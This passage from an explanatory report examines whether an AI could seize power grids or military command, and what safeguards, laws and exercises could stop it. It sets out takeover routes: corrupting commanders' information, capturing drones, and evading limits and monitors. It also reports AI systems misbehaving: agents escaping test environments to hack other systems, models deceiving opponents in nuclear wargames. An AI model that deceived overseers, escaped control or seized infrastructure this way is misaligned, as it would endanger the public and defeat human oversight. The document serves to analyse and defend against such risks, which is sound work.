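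People might do this work willingly if their employer had already put the AI in charge. Crews would be used to following its instructions, and customers would notice nothing as long as the power stayed on. In *AI 2027*, the AI gets its role in power plants in much this way. But such dependence would take years to build, so an AI starting from the grids of 2026 would be unlikely to capture a national grid within weeks.

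### The AI's own electricity

An AI that runs in data centres has a strong reason to keep the grid working. Backup generators would keep its computers on only until the fuel ran out, and a long blackout would stop the factories that make replacement parts. Spreading to household devices would not solve the problem, because most of them need mains electricity too.

However, the AI might need only part of the grid. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand in the April 2025 blackout, according to the engineering publication Digital Substation. A very large data centre using 1,000 megawatts would need about 4% of that, and one beside a power station might not need the public grid. An AI with a few such sites could let the rest of a country lose power and still keep running.

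This is a good reason to think an AI might risk causing a blackout. But a small island is difficult to keep stable, as the Spanish operators found, and a single site would still need fuel, cooling, repairs and an outside telecoms connection. It would also be easy to find, since few places nearby would have power, and people could deliberately cut its supply. Unless the AI already had guards or weapons, it would be safer on a working grid shared with millions of other customers whom nobody wanted to disconnect.

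## Could an AI take over military command?

An AI that commanded weapons could stop people from cutting off its electricity and threaten anyone who tried to take back control. But an armed force consists mostly of people, who follow orders because they believe the orders come from somebody entitled to give them. An AI would have to deceive these people, do without them, or give its orders through a government they already obey.

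### From warning to action

Military command works as a chain. Satellites, radars and other sensors collect information, and warning centres interpret it. Staff officers, increasingly with the help of software, advise a commander. Someone with the legal authority gives an order. Those who receive it authenticate it by checking that it came from that person, and then soldiers, crews or machines carry it out.

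People have publicly discussed three ways an AI might take over a military chain of command. It could corrupt the information or advice that commanders rely on, so that they give orders that serve its goals. It could control autonomous weapons directly. Or governments could delegate authority to it because it decides faster than their officers.

Authentication protects against forged orders, but not against genuine orders that a lawful commander gives because of false information, or orders from an AI that a government has authorised to give them. The main protection against false information is a person who doubts what the machine shows.

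### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, learned that none had detected any missiles, and ended the alert after about six minutes. By then, fighter aircraft had taken off, as had the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

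On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system showed five missiles on their way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't trust the system because it was new. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently registered as the flames of rocket engines.

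The American officers could check the warning against separate equipment. Petrov relied more on his judgement of what an attack would look like and later described his decision as partly a gut feeling.

A missile launched from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, so a six-minute check left most of the warning time. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in ten minutes, and the same check would leave the president four minutes to hear the news, decide and give an order. People under that pressure might act before checking, or hand the check to software.

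An AI could also weaken the check without hurrying anyone. If one system combined the data from every sensor before an officer saw it, the officer would get a single conclusion instead of several separate reports, and an error in that system would look like agreement among the sensors. The two false alarms were accidents, and a deliberate deception would probably be more convincing than either.

### Language models in crisis games

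An AI adviser could do harm even without hidden aims. Researchers have had language models play national leaders in simulated crises to find out what advice the models might give.

An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), tested five models that each ran a group of imaginary countries for two weeks of game time. All five escalated unpredictably. They tended to build up their arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that two simple changes to a similar game greatly reduced escalation, so the results depend partly on how people set the models up.

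Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a longer game with newer models (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Every turn, both models simultaneously assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose an actual one. The options ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told.

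| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or beyond | Reached strategic nuclear threats or beyond | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from a small number of games. Each model appeared 14 times if its game against itself counts twice, so 7% is a single case. That case was a deliberate choice by Gemini, four turns into a game. The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars, though the model had already chosen options close to the top of the scale.

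In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it reached tactical nuclear use every time and won three-quarters of its games against the other models. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing badly. The models could also be deceptive. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but once a crisis turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced.

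The effect of deadlines is worrying because real nuclear decisions might have to be made within minutes. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the scenarios' storylines may explain some of the difference. The game's setup also matters, because no real lives were at stake and a model facing certain defeat on the last turn had nothing left to lose.

Comparing models with people who play the same game partly corrects for this artificiality, because the people aren't risking anything either. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this testing to choices about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

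The games show that some models could argue fluently for using nuclear weapons and plan a deception to go with it. They can't show how often a model would do this in a real crisis. Researchers told the models to act as leaders, so the games also give no evidence that a model would try to take command from the people it advises.

Armed forces already use language models in war. Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds, according to NOTUS's June 2026 article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Many people can review targets at the same time, so the pace doesn't prove that the reviews were careless. But in the first days of the war the United States mistakenly hit a girls' school that it had labelled as a military site, reportedly because its data were out of date. Human approval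 adds little protection when the person relies on the same bad data as the machine.

### Rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, from 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the categories in the 2023 version. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A human-supervised weapon lets an operator watch and halt the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected.

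The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) bans none of these. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As the Congressional Research Service explains, this means people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it by hand. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That claim is stronger than the directive's wording, which allows weapons that choose their targets after a person has switched them on.

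Other parts of the directive would make a takeover harder. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. The limits on time and area work only as long as an AI can't change the software that enforces them. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need, but the Pentagon must tell Congress.

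The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, and it may not cover software that finds targets for many different weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that such software should itself count as a weapon system. Otherwise an AI could in effect choose the targets while a person formally selected each one.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried about the haste and wrote to the Pentagon to ask how it would prevent friendly fire. He warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing incidents. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was less concerned because he trusts the armed forces to want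 reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should write into law the human role in decisions about force.

A U.S. Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would require operators to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, interrupt it and return it to manual control (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The Pentagon would also have to keep records of how weapons selected their targets, and a register of failures and near misses. These records would help people notice when a weapon stopped doing what they intended. The House version was less specific, and in the summer of 2026 it was unclear whether the Senate's rules would become law.

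Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a ban, but the United States doesn't support one. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Countries also disagree on how to define an autonomous weapon.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar read such statements as evidence that nuclear powers prefer to keep AI out of launch authority. That makes deliberate delegation less likely, but the statement is not a treaty and gives neither country a way to check on the other. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so AI could still interpret warnings and advise the people who decide. The errors of 1979 and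 1983 both arose in warning systems. The Senate's draft bill is similarly limited, as it would forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch but not to choose nuclear targets.

Governments may also see an advantage in giving up some control. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people have less opportunity to change their minds. This argument for delegation doesn't depend on the AI's judgment or intelligence.

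### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A military that relies on a commercial AI model also relies on the company that trained it. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) sided with the company on weapons and said the Pentagon's new policy had apparently dropped the requirement for human judgement. But the Congressional Research Service still described that requirement as policy in late March.

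The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It argued that the company's ability to change or restrict its models was itself a danger, since the armed forces might depend on them. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal appeals court accepted this argument in September by two votes to one. In August, a court in California had struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

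By then the White House had adopted the argument as general policy. Its June memorandum requires national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The government was worried about companies and foreign powers, but its argument also applies to an AI with its own aims. Anyone who controls how a model is trained or updated may be able to influence every unit that uses it. In *AI 2027*, the AI gains power over the government from inside the company that built it. A ban on secret changes to models would make this harder.

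However, the same policy could remove a safeguard. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI could shut them down. A developer that couldn't disable a military model would have to persuade the government to do it, even if the developer's researchers were the first to notice a problem. A contract also can't remove an aim that a model acquired in training. To guard against such aims, the memorandum relies on testing and on its requirement that systems be "steerable, and controllable".

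### Military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar think the debate about killer robots has drawn attention away from a greater danger, which they call military AI cyber agents. These agents would plan and carry out attacks on computer networks without human direction, and might copy themselves widely. Unlike software, a robot that escapes human control still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so Dubber and Lazar compare a single rogue machine to an industrial accident.

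They expect governments to build these agents for deterrence, since the agents could damage an enemy's electricity, water or fuel supply. Some governments might want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed their leadership. Competition could then push governments to deploy agents before testing them properly. Such an agent could be dangerous without being superintelligent or wanting power, because its makers would have built it to attack infrastructure.

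When Dubber and Lazar wrote in 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They accept that such systems may be fragile, and that a model spread over many distant computers would run slowly, but regard these as engineering problems. They doubt a ban would work, because governments can't easily verify one and stolen software spreads quickly. They recommend keeping the most capable systems away from proxy groups, developing defences against them, and maintaining manual controls for essential services.

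The attack on Hugging Face strengthens part of this argument. But Dubber and Lazar describe how an AI could cause catastrophic disruption. To take command, it would still have to get soldiers or weapons to obey it.

### Nuclear forces

An AI that reached warning or communications systems could disrupt nuclear command, since ordinary faults have done so. In October 2010, a fault in Wyoming partly locked launch crews out of 50 American missiles for less than an hour by cutting their normal communications, though the forces had a backup. A longer lockout would stop a country from using some of its weapons, but wouldn't let the AI use them.

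Capturing weapons would be much harder. A launch order has to pass through crews and technicians, and Dubber and Lazar point out that physical controls and human overrides can limit the harm even with strategic weapons. An AI would also need people or robots to guard and maintain any weapons it captured. If it kept even a few warheads, it could threaten anyone who tried to switch it off.

The greater danger is that an AI, or a faulty warning, could lead a government to launch its own weapons. People with lawful authority would order the launch, so the AI would not have taken command, but nobody could reverse the result. This could happen within minutes, so the difficulty of taking over an institution within weeks offers little protection.

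*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND Corporation, 2025) examines nuclear war as one of three ways AI might help cause human extinction. According to the news site The Sociable, the researchers judged that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own but could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to do so and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that people are too numerous and widely scattered for nuclear explosions to kill everyone, even if an AI controlled all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. He added that the fires would probably produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs.

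Nuclear war might not end the human species, but an AI takeover doesn't require extinction. A war that killed billions could leave the survivors unable to resist. It could also destroy the power stations and data centres that the AI needed.

### Conventional forces

An AI could probably disrupt a conventional army by interfering with its communications and supplies. Armies train for this because human enemies try to do the same, and units can continue under their existing orders. An AI is unlikely to lock commanders out of a whole army, because officers can send instructions by radio, telephone or messenger, and soldiers can recognise commanders they know.

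Control of an army can change hands within days, as it has in some coups. Plotters need only a few important units, provided the rest don't resist. But they are usually officers whom soldiers already obey. An AI without a recognised position would need human allies who had one, or a government willing to pass on its instructions. With either, soldiers might follow orders without knowing that the AI had written them, and the army's size would be much less of an obstacle. Building such influence from nothing within weeks would be difficult, but an AI that had advised commanders for years might already have it.

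### Drones

An AI that controlled a drone's software would not need to persuade anyone to follow its orders, because a drone has no crew who could refuse. The AI could also lock out the operators and leave the drones carrying on with their last instructions, unless the drones had a reliable way to stop when they lost contact. If a whole fleet ran the same software, one compromise might affect all of it.

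Even so, an AI might not be able to use captured weapons for long. If it seized 10,000 small drones that could each fly for an hour, they would all be on the ground the same day unless somebody recharged and rearmed them. They could do terrible damage first, perhaps at a decisive moment, but holding territory or guarding a data centre for months would take bases, spare parts and workers.

Armed forces are acquiring many more of these machines. In September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the American forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he wants a system that can adapt as quickly as Ukraine's forces have. The command is due to begin work by October 2027. Its task is to build and sustain cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon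 memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). It would have a human four-star commander, and the announced plan does not hand command to an AI. But if robots also took over refuelling, repairs and transport, an AI that captured a fleet could keep it running without human help.

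## What could stop a takeover before it starts?

Trading halts and grid security rules protect a market or a grid no matter who attacks it. Other safeguards act earlier, on the AI or its developer. They affect how capable the AI becomes, whether people notice it seeking power, and what it can reach outside the developer's computers. By early December 2026, companies had adopted some of these safeguards voluntarily, and the European Union had the power to enforce others. The strongest measures were still proposals in the United States.

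### Limits on what an AI can reach

Researchers don't agree on which abilities would let an AI escape human control, or on how much of each it would need. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore concentrate on what people give the AI:

- Deployment context: the AI's job and the place where it does it. An AI that transcribes an army's old documents poses much less risk than one that helps to choose the army's targets.
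- Affordances: the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection.
- Permissions: what it may do with them. An AI might be able to read a social media site but not to post on it.

An AI should get only the tools and permissions that its job requires. For example, an email assistant doesn't need permission to delete messages, since it can tidy the inbox by archiving them, which the user can undo.

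A grid company could apply the same reasoning to a hypothetical AI that recommends changes in power stations' output but can't make them itself. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure as a high-stakes context, along with the armed forces and AI research, because a failure there could do severe harm and spread before anyone could respond. The AI would therefore need strict limits even though it only gives advice. The company would also have to check where the advice goes, because if another program carries it out automatically, the AI is in effect operating the grid.

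| What the adviser might have | Does it need this? | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Live measurements from the grid | Yes | A one-way link that can't carry commands back |
| Weather and demand forecasts | Yes | Staff supply the files, so it needs no internet connection |
| A connection to the switches | No | Leave it out |
| The ability to edit alarms or records of its own advice | No | A separate system keeps them |
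| The ability to ask for more access | Occasionally | Requests go to a separate team, not to the operator on duty |

Not connecting an AI to a system is safer than connecting it and telling it not to use the connection. OpenAI's agents were not supposed to reach the internet, but they could reach it through an internal service.

These limits make it harder for a capable AI to gain control, whatever it wants and whoever built it. But an AI that advises grid operators could still influence the grid through them, and if they accepted almost every recommendation, it would effectively control the grid. A simpler program could check that the grid would survive the loss of its largest line or generator after each recommended change, and operators could regularly work without the adviser. Such checks would probably catch advice that endangered the grid, but would be much less likely to catch advice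 that was safe for the grid and favoured, for example, the data centre where the AI ran.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge two longer-term problems. Restrictions make an AI less useful, so a company whose AI adviser had been right for two years would be tempted to let it operate the switches itself. A much more capable AI might also persuade people to give it more access, or find an unforeseen way around its limits. Stix and colleagues would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

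### What developers can do themselves

A developer can decline to release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Scientific American reported that Anthropic had earlier declined to release its Mythos model to the public because it was too good at finding weaknesses in software.

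These decisions show that companies will sometimes withhold a model because of safety concerns. Withholding a model keeps it out of customers' systems, where it might gain access to a bank or a power company. But the developer can still use it internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, so not releasing them would not have prevented the attack.

Monitoring inside the company is also meant to reveal an attempt to gain power while people can still stop it. OpenAI had left its monitors off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that by October the company was monitoring every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Outside testers have found gaps in such monitoring. Even a good monitor helps only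 if somebody acts on its alerts, and in June OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert.

A company can also let outsiders monitor it. In September Amodei proposed that every leading developer give "employee-like access" to evaluators from organisations such as METR. They would work inside the company, check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. Evaluators make it harder for a company to overlook or conceal a problem, though they can't stop an AI themselves.

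Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that the arrangement wouldn't work without the threat of large fines. Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argued that evaluators earning a fifth of staff salaries would eventually apply to work there, and that the money for similar salaries would probably come from Anthropic's investors.

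METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which an evaluator serving the company's interests would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An evaluator with a legal right to publish, or at least to show a regulator everything, would be a much stronger check.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising President Trump that they would accept more checks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outsider checks it again, and a board committee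 receives the reports and makes sure that staff fix the problems.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). In April, Goldstein's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* had complained that the industry was allowed to "grade its own homework", but argued that the companies would have to act together anyway because Washington was years from agreeing on rules. The accord moves towards what Goldstein wanted, and its outside auditors improve on purely internal checks, but each company's board still makes the final decision. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", and wrote in November that a single company breaking ranks could endanger everyone, even if the others operated safely.

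### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would bind every leading developer. It has five parts, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a leading model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models for dangers that include loss of control. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
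3. Every leading developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The risk assessments and evaluators would help people notice a dangerous model, and the power to block it could stop it from gaining access to anything important. The last two principles address the rise in capability, the first link in the chain. For the speed limit, Amodei suggests making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

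Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which could grow longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the model).

The simple growth model from earlier shows how a waiting period could slow a very fast takeoff. If r is 2 and the first doubling of capability takes 12 days, capability rises without limit in about six weeks. With a 60-day wait on every improvement, the first improved version could not start work until day 72. Until then, the original version would do all the research at its original speed, and capability would rise about twelvefold. That is still a very large rise, but people would have had 60 days to examine the first improved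 version before it joined the research.

However, Amodei's wait would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by making many small improvements. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new version with the last version that completed the wait, rather than with the one just before it.

In more detailed models, the wait would gain less time than Amodei hopes for. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) models a wait of 60 to 90 days that begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement. This wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait continued throughout takeoff, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Postponing the training run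 would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each of several generations of models. But each wait delays progress by less than its full length, because research continues in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, as Lifland did, so their result doesn't independently confirm his.

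In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock point out that these proposals wouldn't provide that much time. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's pledge to slowing down to 85.

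Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose AI's benefits. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If the two countries could not reach one, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing to China.

### Laws in force and laws proposed

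In December 2026 Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with the main rules and pledges already in place.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Link it mainly acts on | Status in early December 2026 |
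|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers | What the AI can reach | In force; the Commission gained these powers on 2 August |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Tells developers to identify, respond to and report critical safety incidents, including loss of control | Whether people notice | Enacted in 2025 |
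| White House Accord | Internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards | Whether people notice | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | The powers common to all three proposals, but no binding federal safety standards | What the AI can reach | Proposed |
| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Would require approval before the release of an advanced model | What the AI can reach | Proposed |
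| SAFE AI Act | Would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for models' unintended actions against others, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow | All of them, including the rise in capability | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The SAFE AI Act is the closest to Amodei's principles, and the only one of the three that Transformer describes as allowing limits on the growth of capabilities. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it became law in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research before then.

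None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. This is a change from June, when Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed blocking state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with companies still liable for harm they negligently cause even if they obey that law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

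Passing any of this will be difficult. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats, who have promised to make AI a priority, take control of both houses in January. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now be willing to work with Democrats.

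The EU can already inspect AI models and block their access to its market, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

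The investigations could help settle whether European law covers AI that a company is still testing. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the law, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the law would do little to regulate the kind of tests in which the worst incidents so far have happened. The American MONITOR Act has a similar weakness, since a company doesn't need approval for a model that it keeps for itself. Amodei's plan would close this gap by letting the government block training and internal use. Lifland supports that power but doubts that officials could avoid contested judgement calls, because nobody can yet assess these risks reliably.

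### Who benefits from the rules

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, for instance by making the rules too expensive for smaller competitors to follow. Karpf had made a related complaint in September, saying that Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic" because they would require other companies to adopt practices Anthropic already had. Sacks welcomed the voluntary accord as companies "accepting responsibility", but Karpf wants the government to regulate the industry more aggressively and set the terms itself.

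The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while it campaigned. But it is a better argument against letting Anthropic write the details than against the safeguards. A waiting period would be a considerable burden on the leading company, which has the most capable models to hold back, though it would also slow the rivals trying to overtake it. Lawmakers can protect small developers directly. The original FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July, set requirements that varied with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

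### China and models that anyone can download

If American companies slowed down alone, Chinese companies might catch up. Amodei, quoted by Stanton, proposes slowing China too by blocking its access to advanced chips and foreign data centres, protecting American companies' secrets, and cracking down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. They therefore disagree largely about how long the safety research will take, which matters because a country can probably slow down alone for a few months but can't do so for a decade.

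Some of China's models are also open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The true gap is probably wider, because leading companies have stronger unreleased models. But Amodei's proposed waiting period is also about three months, so an open-weight model could match a leading public model soon after the waiting period ended.

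Once people have downloaded a model with dangerous abilities, its developer can't monitor every copy or take it back. Withholding a dangerous model and placing evaluators inside a few American companies would then keep similar abilities out of circulation only for a while. A bank or a grid company can still decide what any AI may connect to, wherever the AI was developed.

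## Could people regain control once a takeover had begun?

If an AI got past the safeguards, people would first have to recognise what was happening. They would then have to stop the AI, or at least take back the systems it had reached. The RAND Corporation has studied both tasks, in exercises with government officials and in a review of extreme countermeasures.

### Identifying the attacker

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, participants played the president's senior national security advisers. Fifty people took part. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and most of the others were policy analysts.

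The exercise begins after a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The targets include driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power companies. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

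Participants' priorities for the first week depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. The United States could hardly do both at once, so wrongly blaming China might start a war with the country whose help it most needed.

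Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

They also named three things the government would need before such a crisis:

- A way to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly, probably with help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts.
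- Infrastructure that could survive the attack, with backup systems and secure communications.
- A detailed plan for finding compromised machines, tracking them and shutting them down.

Many participants thought that without such preparation, an effective response to an AI that had spread so far might be nearly impossible. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

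The exercise provides useful evidence about what officials would lack in a crisis. It provides little evidence about how an AI would behave, because RAND wrote that part in advance. It may also make a takeover look too easy to recognize, because the participants get a definite answer after a week. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, even though they were running on its own computers. An AI like the one in *AI 2027* might never give officials a reason to hold an emergency meeting, because it gains power by being useful.

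### Warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a way to spot trouble earlier. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats such as an impending attack. They list seven signs that people may be losing control of an AI:

- Scheming: it secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate.
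- Manipulation: it exploits vulnerable people, or works with other AIs to get round human control.
- Deception: it systematically misleads people, for example by leaving out important information.
- Self-preservation: it tries to avoid being shut down, corrected or replaced.
- Unauthorised acquisition of resources: it obtains permissions, data or human help that nobody allowed it to have.
- Goal misgeneralisation: it pursues a goal that led to good results in training but does harm in new situations.
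- Drift: its behaviour gradually gets worse over the time it is in use.

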